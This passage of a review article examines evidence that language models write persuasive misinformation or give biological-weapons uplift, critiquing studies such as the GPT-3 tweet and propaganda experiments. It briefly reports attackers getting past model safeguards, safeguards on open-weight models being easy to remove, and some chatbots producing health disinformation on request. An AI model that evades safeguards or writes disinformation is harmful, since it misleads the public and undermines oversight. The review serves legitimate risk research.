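# Misuse of language models for persuasive misinformation and for biological weapons: the evidence and the limits of safeguards

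## The two risks and what it takes to show them

Researchers who study the misuse of large language models, which are programs that write text in response to written requests, often warn both that models can already produce convincing misinformation and that future ones might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) count disinformation among the harmful outputs that users can already get from a model, say future models could "potentially" help with biological weapons, and connect both risks to weak safeguards. They note that more than a decade of research has found no reliable defence against inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) had raised much the same worries in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, but added that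 recent studies had found models no more helpful than an internet search for weapons work.

Researchers can test the misinformation claim with an experiment on readers because it is about the present. The biological claim is a forecast, and Howe and colleagues present it as one.

Misinformation here, as in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), means false or misleading content, whether or not its author intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that is meant to deceive. Wei and colleagues attribute the danger partly to a model's ability to produce fluent, authoritative-sounding falsehoods in seconds, and partly to its ability to rewrite the same falsehood for different audiences and languages.

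### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which will continue almost any text a user supplies, including harmful text.

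Developers then train the model further. In the most common method, people rate its answers and the training favours the kind they rate highly. This teaches the model to hold a conversation and to decline some requests. Developers want refusals because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap heavily. A student, a health official or an attacker could use the same words to ask about the weak points in a country's defences against biological threats.

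Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training text, but filtering at that scale is expensive and error-prone. Without filtering, the knowledge stays in the weights, and the model is trained to refuse requests for it. Anwar and colleagues point out that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the original training did, which leaves gaps where the model does not refuse.

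How much a developer can do about those gaps depends on who runs the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and users only send text and get text back. A company that hosts its model this way can filter requests and answers, close accounts, and fix a fault for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a private copy. Publication cannot be undone, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

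### Four meanings of "more persuasive than humans"

People often reduce comparisons of machine-written and human-written misinformation to the claim that the machine is more persuasive. That claim can refer to at least four different findings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

"Persuasive" may refer to credibility, meaning how often readers judge a text to be accurate. The 2023 experiment with tweets by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, measured this. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) also measured it, and found that people could have more trouble spotting misinformation from models such as ChatGPT than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, a survey by Chen and Shu (2023), summarises the GPT-3 result as "misinformation that is more compelling". "Compelling" is a strong word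 for this result, because a reader who marks a tweet as true may forget it a minute later.

In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people mistook the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. This would help anyone running fake accounts, but it doesn't show that people believed what they read, because people often disbelieve other humans. Knowing the source doesn't offer much protection either, since labels that mark content as AI-generated have not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

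To measure persuasion, researchers typically ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them a text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. The persuasion effect is the shift in percentage points compared with a group that got no such message. In an experiment on policy issues with 25,982 participants, texts written by models moved agreement by 9 points and texts written by people by 8. In another experiment, on trivia questions with money at stake, a conversation with a model moved beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for a conversation with a person.

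The margin over humans is one point in one experiment and eight in the other, and it depends heavily on the topic, the format and which people the researchers recruited. Models do best against people with no special skill at persuasion. Four of the seven experiments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares had no human baseline, so they can show that a model influences people but not that it does so better than a person would.

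Changing what people do is an even more demanding test, and there is less evidence on it. By one estimate, complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. In a laboratory study of deliberate sabotage with 108 participants, a model's interference raised the error rate by 40 points. Neither result concerns public misinformation. Someone who shifts a few points on a survey scale may also still vote the same way.

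### Uplift, and why a ratio needs its base

For biological weapons, the corresponding measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Marginal risk is a wider idea, the risk a model adds for society beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. By either measure, a chatbot that only repeats a textbook adds very little if people can find the textbook with one search.

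However, the baseline for marginal risk changes as new models are released. If each of ten successive models raises a risk by 10% over the model before it, each increase looks minor on its own, but the final risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation.

Studies often report uplift as a ratio, which means little without the success rate people would have without the model. In a hypothetical case where a model doubles the chance of success, it would add ten successes among a thousand people who try if that rate were 1%, and three hundred if it were 30%.

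Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Read as a plain multiple, this ratio fits a rise from 2% to about 8% as well as one from 20% to about 83%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes from tests of this sort that models can enable more people to use biological expertise, but how many more depends on the accuracy rates behind the ratio.

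It also depends on who those people are. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly well-resourced groups to get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but think even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises a lone beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and a skilled team's from 40% to 50%. The beginner's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points, while the team's grows by a quarter, or ten points. But if a thousand beginners and ten teams try, the model adds, on average, three successes among the beginners and one among the teams. A usable estimate of uplift therefore gives the chance of success with and without the model and specifies the group it describes.

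### Reading an experiment

A trial might give 100 novices a language model and the internet, and give another 100, the control group, only the internet. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ in little except access to the model. Before the trial, the researchers preregister it, which means they publish their hypotheses and the analysis they plan to run. This keeps them from measuring twenty things and reporting whichever one came out well.

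Now suppose that 10 people succeed with the model and 5 without it. The estimated uplift is five points, but another 200 novices would have produced a somewhat different number. To account for this chance variation, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. Here it runs from roughly −2 to +12 points, so the data are compatible both with the model giving no help and with it adding twelve points. Researchers would report "no statistically significant difference", which readers regularly take to mean "no difference".

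Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The imaginary trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%. Persuasion researchers can recruit that many people, and one of the experiments on policy issues had 76,977 participants. Studies of biological uplift have been far smaller. Anwar and colleagues observed in 2024 that the existing ones had small samples and inconclusive results. They wanted tests in real laboratories, with help from people who know how to run clinical trials.

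Law and ethics limit what these studies can test, however many participants they have. Law and international treaties rule out trials in which people try to make a biological weapon, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Readers then have to judge how well success at those tasks would carry over to making a weapon. Ethics also restricts persuasion research, because a fully realistic test would mean misleading people about things that matter to them.

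### Many small harms and one large one

The harm from misinformation depends on the total number of people it persuades. A false story that changes one mind in a hundred would probably go unnoticed in a lecture hall, but among a million readers it changes ten thousand minds. Average effects of a percentage point or two can therefore matter if the story reaches enough people. Language models make the text cheaper to produce, but reaching an audience often costs more than writing, and competing messages may weaken the effect on those who read it. Even so, a campaign that persuades only 1% of its audience can achieve everything its sponsor wanted.

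A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so the average attempt matters little. But success requires a chain of steps, some of them physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that information is only one part of this chain, and that no harm can follow until someone has physically tested and released a biological product. The paper's judgement that models added nothing meaningful to an internet search applies to the models of 2024. Its point about the chain applies to any model, because even with written advice, someone still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

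A difficult physical step limits how much written advice can help, for as long as that step remains difficult. Suppose a project has four independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance. The project then succeeds about 6% of the time, and written advice that makes one step certain doubles this to 12.5%. But if one of the other steps has only a 1% chance, the same advice raises the total from 0.125% to 0.25%, which is also a doubling but adds almost nothing. Physical steps may become easier with automation. Chan and colleagues describe laboratories in which models plan experiments and robots carry them out.

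Imperfect safeguards are also a bigger problem for biological weapons than for misinformation. A filter that blocks 99 of every 100 requests for false articles removes nearly all of a propagandist's supply from that model. The same filter does much less against one determined person who needs a single complete answer. If each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would give that person a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Actual safeguards have done worse against skilled attackers. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Repeated attempts are one reason developers of hosted models monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

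## The 2023 experiment with GPT-3 tweets

People who claim that language models write more convincing misinformation than humans most often cite an experiment on tweets. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge tweets, half written by GPT-3 and half by Twitter users. They collected the answers in October and November 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, so most respondents had probably never used a chatbot of this kind.

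The researchers picked eleven topics on which false claims are common, including climate change, vaccine safety, evolution, homeopathy for cancer and the flat Earth. For each topic, they had GPT-3 write ten true tweets and ten false ones, and they searched Twitter for true and false tweets by ordinary users. Two of the three researchers labelled all of these separately and kept only tweets on which they agreed. The resulting set had 220 tweets, with five true and five false tweets by GPT-3 and five true and five false tweets by Twitter users for each topic.

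Respondents, mostly from the UK, Australia, Canada, the US and Ireland, joined through Facebook advertisements. Each saw one randomly chosen tweet per topic, shown as an image with an invented user name. They judged whether each tweet was accurate or misinformation, and whether a real person or an AI had written it.

| Kind of tweet | Readers judged it accurate | Readers thought a person wrote it | Average time to answer |
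|---|---|---|---|
| True, by Twitter users | 72% | 67% | 29 seconds |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% | 21 seconds |
| False, by Twitter users | 8% | 60% | 23 seconds |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 60% | 20 seconds |

Readers recognised the false human tweets as false 92% of the time and the false GPT-3 tweets 89% of the time. They therefore mistook 8% of the false human tweets for true ones and 11% of the false GPT-3 tweets, an increase of three percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would come up by chance about three times in a thousand (P = 0.0032).

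Spitale and colleagues call this effect small and warn that a sample as large as theirs can make small differences highly statistically significant. They still think the effect matters because so many posts circulate. To fool as many people with the human tweets as with GPT-3's, a propagandist would need about 38% more readers. That is a handicap when readers are hard to reach, but only a minor one if a network of automated accounts can post more.

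Readers were more likely to call a tweet accurate when GPT-3 had written it, whether the tweet was true or false, but the difference was four times as large for true tweets, at twelve percentage points. Overall, they judged 87% of GPT-3's tweets correctly and 82% of the human ones. Spitale and colleagues therefore suggest using models to draft public health messages, with trained people checking them.

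Respondents were essentially unable to tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and they labelled 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's as human. Over the survey, their confidence in spotting misinformation rose, but their confidence in spotting AI text fell by about a point, to 1.7 out of 5, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty.

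### Where the three points could come from

The human tweets came from a search of ordinary users' posts. Professional propagandists would be harder for GPT-3 to match. The researchers adjusted GPT-3's settings until its output resembled social media posts, removed unfinished sentences and left out tweets that did not match the request. Someone running an influence operation would probably do the same, so the comparison is fair, but the results apply to GPT-3 with a human editor.

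The researchers also excluded debatable claims from both sides, so that every tweet was clearly true or false. The remaining falsehoods were fairly blunt and concerned well-known subjects, which helps explain why readers caught about nine in ten. The experiment provides much less evidence about misinformation that stretches a fact or leaves out context.

The P value is also less reassuring than it looks, because it accounts for how much the result might change with other respondents but not with other tweets. There were only 55 false tweets from each source. If two of GPT-3's 55 had fooled 90% of readers and the other 53 had done no better than the human tweets, GPT-3's average would still have been the 11% observed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but repeating the experiment with new tweets would be more useful than repeating it with new respondents.

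The survey was a quiz, and respondents knew from the start that they would get a score. Most people scrolling through a feed are not checking each post for errors. Readers on their guard catch more falsehoods of every kind, which lowers both error rates and may narrow the gap between them. The gap could be wider in ordinary use, or it could disappear because readers would see the account behind a post and its earlier posts, which the experiment left out. The respondents were also not a cross-section of the public, since they had chosen to click on an advertisement for the survey, and many were between 42 and 76 and had a degree.

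The experiment's most important limitation is that it measured credibility, not persuasion. Someone who marked an anti-vaccine tweet as accurate may have held that view for years. Yet the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, says the model is good at producing "highly persuasive disinformation". The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (October 2026) also describes GPT-3's falsehoods as "more persuasive" than human ones. Researchers have measured changes in belief in other experiments, with longer articles and with conversations such as those in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), but this experiment can't show whether the tweets changed anyone's beliefs.

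### When the model did not produce the falsehood

GPT-3 fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for a true tweet, but only 80 of 102 requests for a false one. It failed to produce false tweets more often on some topics, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Spitale and colleagues suspect that its training text contained so many rebuttals of that claim that a rebuttal was often the most likely output. If so, these failures were a side effect of the data, unlike the trained refusals that developers now rely on.

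Those refusals vary widely by company. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested six chatbots with 30 direct requests each for false health information. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Claude (Sonnet 4.5) and Gemini (3.0 Pro) produced none. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI each produced it 14 times, and xAI's Grok 4 produced it 19 times.

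Models refused requests for election content less often in an earlier test. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) put 2,200 requests about British elections to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Only three models refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Two of those, Llama 2 and Gemma, also refused some harmless questions about elections, and all three refused more often when asked to write from a right-wing point of view. The oldest models seldom refused, but much of what they wrote was incoherent.

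### Which humans, and which falsehoods

Four years before the tweet experiment, raters in another study had already found machine-written propaganda more trustworthy than human propaganda. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that could write a whole news article from a headline, a date and the name of a website. They took articles from known propaganda sites and had Grover write new ones from the same details. Three paid raters scored each article for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3, and there were 100 articles of each type. The human propaganda averaged 2.19 and Grover's version 2.42 (P = 0.01).

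Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style. Grover had learned its style from 5,000 news sites indexed by Google News, and it seems to have given the propaganda some of their polish. But when Grover wrote ordinary news from the details of articles in reputable outlets, raters scored its versions below the originals.

This fits the tweet results fairly well, since GPT-3's biggest advantage there was also over people who weren't professional writers, the Twitter users explaining something true. In both experiments, the model may have done better because it wrote cleaner prose than the humans did.

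Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) found the opposite in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*. They showed 988 Americans twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten written by humans and ten by GPT-4, a more capable model than GPT-3. Respondents rated the human falsehoods as accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3%. The humans' 13-point lead was much larger than GPT-3's three-point lead.

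Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of text explains the difference. Tweets by ordinary people often contain grammatical slips that make readers suspicious, whereas human-written news doesn't. That may be part of it, but the choice of falsehoods looks at least as important. The human items came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, and fact-checkers tend to take up claims that are already spreading. GPT-4 had to invent its own from a one-line request. It claimed, for example, that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places, which many people could reject from experience. Hardly anyone could check from memory the human item claiming that the US emergency agency had proposed martial law.

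Respondents were about equally willing to share the human items (11.6%) and GPT-4's (11.9%). Accuracy ratings were only weakly correlated with willingness to share (0.16), so a more credible falsehood will not necessarily spread further.

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu separated style from content by having ChatGPT reword false political news written by people while keeping the claims the same. Ten raters spotted 40.7% of the human originals and 38.4% of the versions ChatGPT had only paraphrased, a negligible difference. They spotted just 24.2% of the versions it had rewritten in a new style and 21.4% of those it had expanded from a sentence or so into a full article.

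These drops are large and statistically strong, even with ten raters. But every item the raters judged was false. A rater who trusts smooth prose and a rater who trusts everything would both score badly on such a set, so the experiment can't show whether raters became worse at telling true from false or just less suspicious. In the tweet experiment, which did include true items, GPT-3's tweets made readers less suspicious and slightly better at telling true tweets from false ones.

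These experiments suggest that models of that period were better at presenting a falsehood than at inventing one. Grover and ChatGPT started from claims that people had made up, and GPT-3 wrote about familiar myths. GPT-4 did worst when it had to come up with the idea itself. This is a guess from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways, and it may not hold for newer models.

The largest comparison so far found almost no difference. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person rated eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, four by humans and four by AI, with two true and two false items in each group. GPT-4o produced the AI items by expanding an existing headline into a short text and adding a picture.

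False items by GPT-4o scored about 0.05 points higher than false items by humans on a four-point scale of how real they seemed. True items scored 0.45 points higher than false ones, so whether an item was true affected its score about nine times as much as whether AI or a human wrote it. True items by GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than those by humans, as had happened with GPT-3. Willingness to share, measured across true and false items together, was nearly the same for AI items (1.86) and human ones (1.84).

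The study used 24 items on one subject, so chance in the choice of material could still matter, though with so many respondents, chance in who took part hardly does. The pictures differed along with the text, so the small gap can't be attributed to the writing alone. Local experts also translated everything from English into each country's language. If a model's advantage lies in its phrasing, these human translators may have removed some of it for most respondents.

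Readers' ability to catch falsehoods also depends on how much they already know. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested 749 American adults on claims about recent events, with the false ones written by GPT-4o. Participants who received no advice beforehand rated a true claim above a false one 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The equivalent figure for GPT-3's tweets in the 2023 experiment is about 87%. The 2026 test included no human-written falsehoods, so it can't show that the model did better than a person would have. But it suggests that the 2023 error rates, which come from subjects like the flat Earth, understate how often readers misjudge breaking news.

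Lessons in common persuasion tactics, with a reminder that such tactics don't make a claim false, raised the figure from 76% to 80%. The improvement was not statistically significant on the main measure, which was the gap between average ratings of true and false claims. It was clearer for claims on topics participants found unfamiliar.

### Spotting the machine

The finding about authorship has held up better than the one about credibility. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in the UK whether election disinformation, in the form of articles, account profiles, posts and replies, was written by a human or an AI. Participants attributed the output of nine of the 13 models to humans at least half the time. The rate was highest for Llama 3, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Newer models generally passed as human more often than older ones, and some small models that can run on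 an ordinary computer did about as well as GPT-4. Participants saw 15 items from the same model at each stage, which should have made repeated phrases easier to notice.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) likewise found no significant difference between machine-written and human-written news texts in how human they seemed to readers. The study had 1,054 participants and covered six models, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written. With so few human-written texts, it could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

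The tweet experiment shows that passing as human has little to do with being believed. Readers thought a person had written 60% of GPT-3's false tweets, but they still rejected 89% of the false tweets.

Software has sometimes done much better than people at identifying machine text. Zellers and colleagues trained detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and tested them on an even mix of machine-written and human-written articles. The best detector built on another model was right 73% of the time, and one built on Grover itself was right 92% of the time. But a defender needs thousands of samples from the attacker's model, and ideally the model too. Such a detector also flags machine-written text whether or not it is true, so it would flag an accurate article that a newsroom had drafted with AI.

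Like human readers, a detector that looks for falsehood can miss more machine-written falsehoods than human-written ones. Chen and Shu had GPT-4 judge the political news items, and it caught 48.6% of the human-written ones but only 22.0% of those that ChatGPT had expanded into full articles. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step first, it caught 62.6% and 41.6%, respectively. The gap did not appear for celebrity gossip, where GPT-4 without this reasoning caught about 4% of the human-written falsehoods and 5% of the machine versions.

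## GPT-3 against real propaganda articles

The tweet experiment did not show whether GPT-3's falsehoods change anyone's beliefs. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured persuasion directly. It compared GPT-3's writing with articles that real propagandists had published, a more demanding comparison than tweets by ordinary users.

The researchers took six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the governments of Iran or Russia. They summarized each article's main point in one plain sentence. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Several of the six claims are false or debatable.

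The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic because its output varies, and a single article might have been unusually good or bad. They discarded only articles that were much shorter or longer than the human ones, so the final 18 included GPT-3's failures.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took the survey. Each rated their agreement with four of the six claims, chosen at random, without reading an article about them. These answers served as the control. Each person then read one article on each of the two remaining topics and rated those claims.

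### The two effects

| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Persuasion effect | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-topic articles removed | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, input edited by a person | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
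| GPT-3, input edited and best of three articles kept | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

GPT-3's unedited articles had 83% of the effect of the originals (19.1 divided by 23.0). The ratio of the raw agreement figures, 92% (43.5 divided by 47.4), overstates GPT-3's relative effect because it includes the quarter of people who agreed without reading anything. To get 1,000 more people to agree, a propagandist would need about 4,350 readers for the original articles and 5,240 for GPT-3's, or 20% more.

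Goldstein and colleagues' charts show 95% confidence intervals that account for each person having answered several questions. The 3.9-point gap between the original articles and GPT-3's full set was statistically significant. The effects were fairly similar across parties, age groups and news habits.

Both effects look much larger than the 8 or 9 points that texts on policy issues achieved in the experiment with 25,982 participants, but the two studies use different measures. Goldstein and colleagues mainly measure the share of people who agree. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts as fully persuaded, whereas the same step on a scale from 0 to 100 would count as 25 points.

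### What a person added

Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim in either the title or the body. When the researchers removed them, agreement rose to 45.6% and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. To lower the average that much, the two articles must have scored about 19 points below the others on the same topics. That is roughly the whole effect of a typical GPT-3 article, so they seem to have persuaded almost nobody. GPT-3's shortfall came mostly from occasionally failing to make the intended claim, and anyone who reads the articles before publishing them can fix that.

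The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-3's effect in this experiment as 21.2 points, compared with 23 for the human-written articles. The GPT-3 figure matches the result after the two failed outputs were removed, so it reflects GPT-3 with a person checking its output.

The original propaganda contained typing and grammatical errors, perhaps because its writers were not native English speakers. The researchers therefore also had a fluent English speaker edit the prompts given to GPT-3. With the edited prompts, agreement reached 46.4%, one percentage point below the originals and not statistically different from them.

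Only the highest figure, 52.7%, puts GPT-3 ahead of the propagandists, and it is the least trustworthy. The researchers got it by keeping only the GPT-3 article on each topic that had scored best with readers. Stafford, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review of the same title as the study, objects that dropping the weaker articles necessarily raises the average. Some of the gain is also luck. If 400 people had read each article and all three on a topic were equally persuasive, the best would still score about two points above their average. The actual gain was 6.3 points, so some of the articles probably were better than others. But the comparison included only one propagandist article per topic, and picking the best of three would have raised the propagandists' score too.

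Only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well on both measures. The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear a new kind of propaganda that readers can't resist. The more worrying result is that a model from 2020, with a few minutes of human attention per article, came close to matching what real campaigns had paid people to write.

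### Cheap text

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money propagandists could save by using language models. From reports of pay and quotas at Russian operations, he put the average cost of a short human-written post at about 44 cents. Running a model cost around a cent per post at the prices of the time, but few propagandists would publish everything a model wrote, so someone would still have to read the output and choose what to publish.

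The saving then depends on how much faster a person can check a post than write one, and what share of the model's posts are usable. If checking is four times as fast as writing and half the posts are usable, the worker checks two posts for each one published, which takes half as long as writing one. If only a quarter were usable, the worker would check four and save no time. Musser tried a range of plausible speeds and found that models begin to save money when roughly 25% of their output is usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

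GPT-3's articles made the intended point in 16 of 18 cases (89%). That is far above Musser's 25%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Musser's estimates are for short posts and an article can make its point and still be too clumsy to publish. Nearly all the remaining cost is labour, so a better model would save money mainly by needing less checking, even if its articles were no more persuasive.

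These savings matter most when an operation needs many different texts, such as replies from hundreds of fake accounts or daily stories for a fake news site. If 5,000 people read an article, the cost of writing it is trivial per reader, and a campaign that pays for its audience would do better to use the more persuasive text. Human propagandists often save time by pasting the same words repeatedly, which helps investigators connect the accounts. In a policy brief on their experiment, Goldstein and colleagues warn that a model can tell the same story in many styles, so the articles seem to come from unrelated people. It can also do this for someone who isn't fluent in the audience's language. *Generative propaganda* found that AI tools increased the number and range of articles at a state-backed website.

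Musser notes, however, that maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for the content may cost some operations more than writing does. Stafford doubts that the effort of writing low-quality text ever limited propaganda. If he is right, a 70% saving on writing would change little unless propagandists spent the money on better accounts and websites, as Goldstein and colleagues expect. Goldstein told Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, that a campaign's use of AI does not prove that the campaign works.

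### One article, read once

The participants answered immediately after reading, so the experiment can't show whether they still agreed a week later. They read one article per topic and saw no rebuttal. In a real campaign, people might see the same story many times, which would probably strengthen the effect, but they might also see rebuttals.

Stafford also points out that the survey asked whether a claim was true just after the article had asserted it, so people with no strong opinion may have agreed because they had just been told so. This would inflate the effects of both the original and the GPT-3 articles. If it added ten points to each, the real effects would be 13.0 and 9.1 points, and GPT-3 would have 70% of the originals' effect instead of 83%. The ratio is therefore less certain than the 3.9-point gap, which would stay the same.

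The topics probably made both the real propaganda and GPT-3's articles more persuasive, because few Americans have firm views on subjects like the oil regions of Syria. In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein said such articles might sway people less on a question like which candidate they prefer in a two-party election.

Model-written text can also influence opinion on familiar subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports significant changes in attitude in three experiments with 4,829 people, on policies that included an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. But the size of the effect depends on the issue. In the experiment with 25,982 participants, messages about veterans' healthcare shifted Americans' attitudes much more than messages about affirmative action, on which many had presumably already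 taken sides.

### Have newer models done better?

Goldstein and colleagues thought their estimate might be a lower bound. Models were improving quickly, and the researchers expected newer ones to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. A propagandist could also use a model to show people many articles, while the experiment tested only one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the broadest check on the comparison with humans. It combines the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers divided each difference by the spread of people's answers, a measure called Hedges' g. The average was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a scale from 0 to 100 where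 answers typically vary by 30 points, the models would have an advantage of 0.6 points, with a range from 1.4 points worse than people to 2.8 points better.

Models and people were about equally persuasive on average, but results varied widely between studies, and by the usual statistic about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic or the format explained the differences, and no single factor made a significant difference. When they analysed all three together, models were far less persuasive relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. But they estimated five effects from 12 data points, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

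The meta-analysis is a poor test of Goldstein and colleagues' prediction. Seven of its 12 comparisons used single messages, all from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One of the seven is the propaganda experiment.

An automated version of the meta-analysis was slightly more favourable to the models. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts their results and combines them. Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both papers. The system included eight studies and found a g of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), or about four points on the same imaginary scale. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar, but the human-led analysis finds no clear difference, the automated one finds a small advantage for models, and their intervals barely overlap. The human-led result is safer to rely on, partly because the automated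 system wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. In both analyses, smaller studies tended to report different effects from larger ones, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished.

Experiments that compare models directly suggest that single messages quickly became more persuasive and then levelled off. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models of very different sizes on 25,982 participants. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 points of persuasion, so every further gain required a much larger model. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, among the best models of early 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. No model was significantly more persuasive than the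 messages written by human researchers.

Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were given. Once the researchers adjusted for these factors, size no longer made a significant difference. GPT-3's two failed articles fit this pattern. The best models already had perfect scores for staying on task, so they could not improve on that measure.

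More recent models do persuade readers more than ordinary writers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs about political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced a new version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit but usually left alone. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement before and after reading either the original or the AI version. The AI versions moved readers 1.41 points further on a scale from 0 to 100.

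That advantage depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer, for instance by making the writer seem more confident or better informed. The AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive when those impressions had changed a lot, but no more persuasive when they had changed little. The changes tended to be largest when the person's own paragraph was weak, so a skilled propagandist would probably gain less.

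Goldstein and colleagues were therefore right that newer models would be at least as persuasive, but the improvement in single texts has been modest. These experiments didn't test Goldstein and colleagues' point about repeated exposure, because people saw only one text per issue. Conversation has brought larger gains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a 200-word message moved people by about 7 points whether it came from GPT-4o or from GPT-4.5, which was trained with roughly five times as much computing power. In conversation, the two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than in a single message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than champion debaters in live text chats.

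## Chatbots that argue for false beliefs

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to each person's particular doubts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can talk people into a conspiracy theory this way. The current version of the paper is titled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

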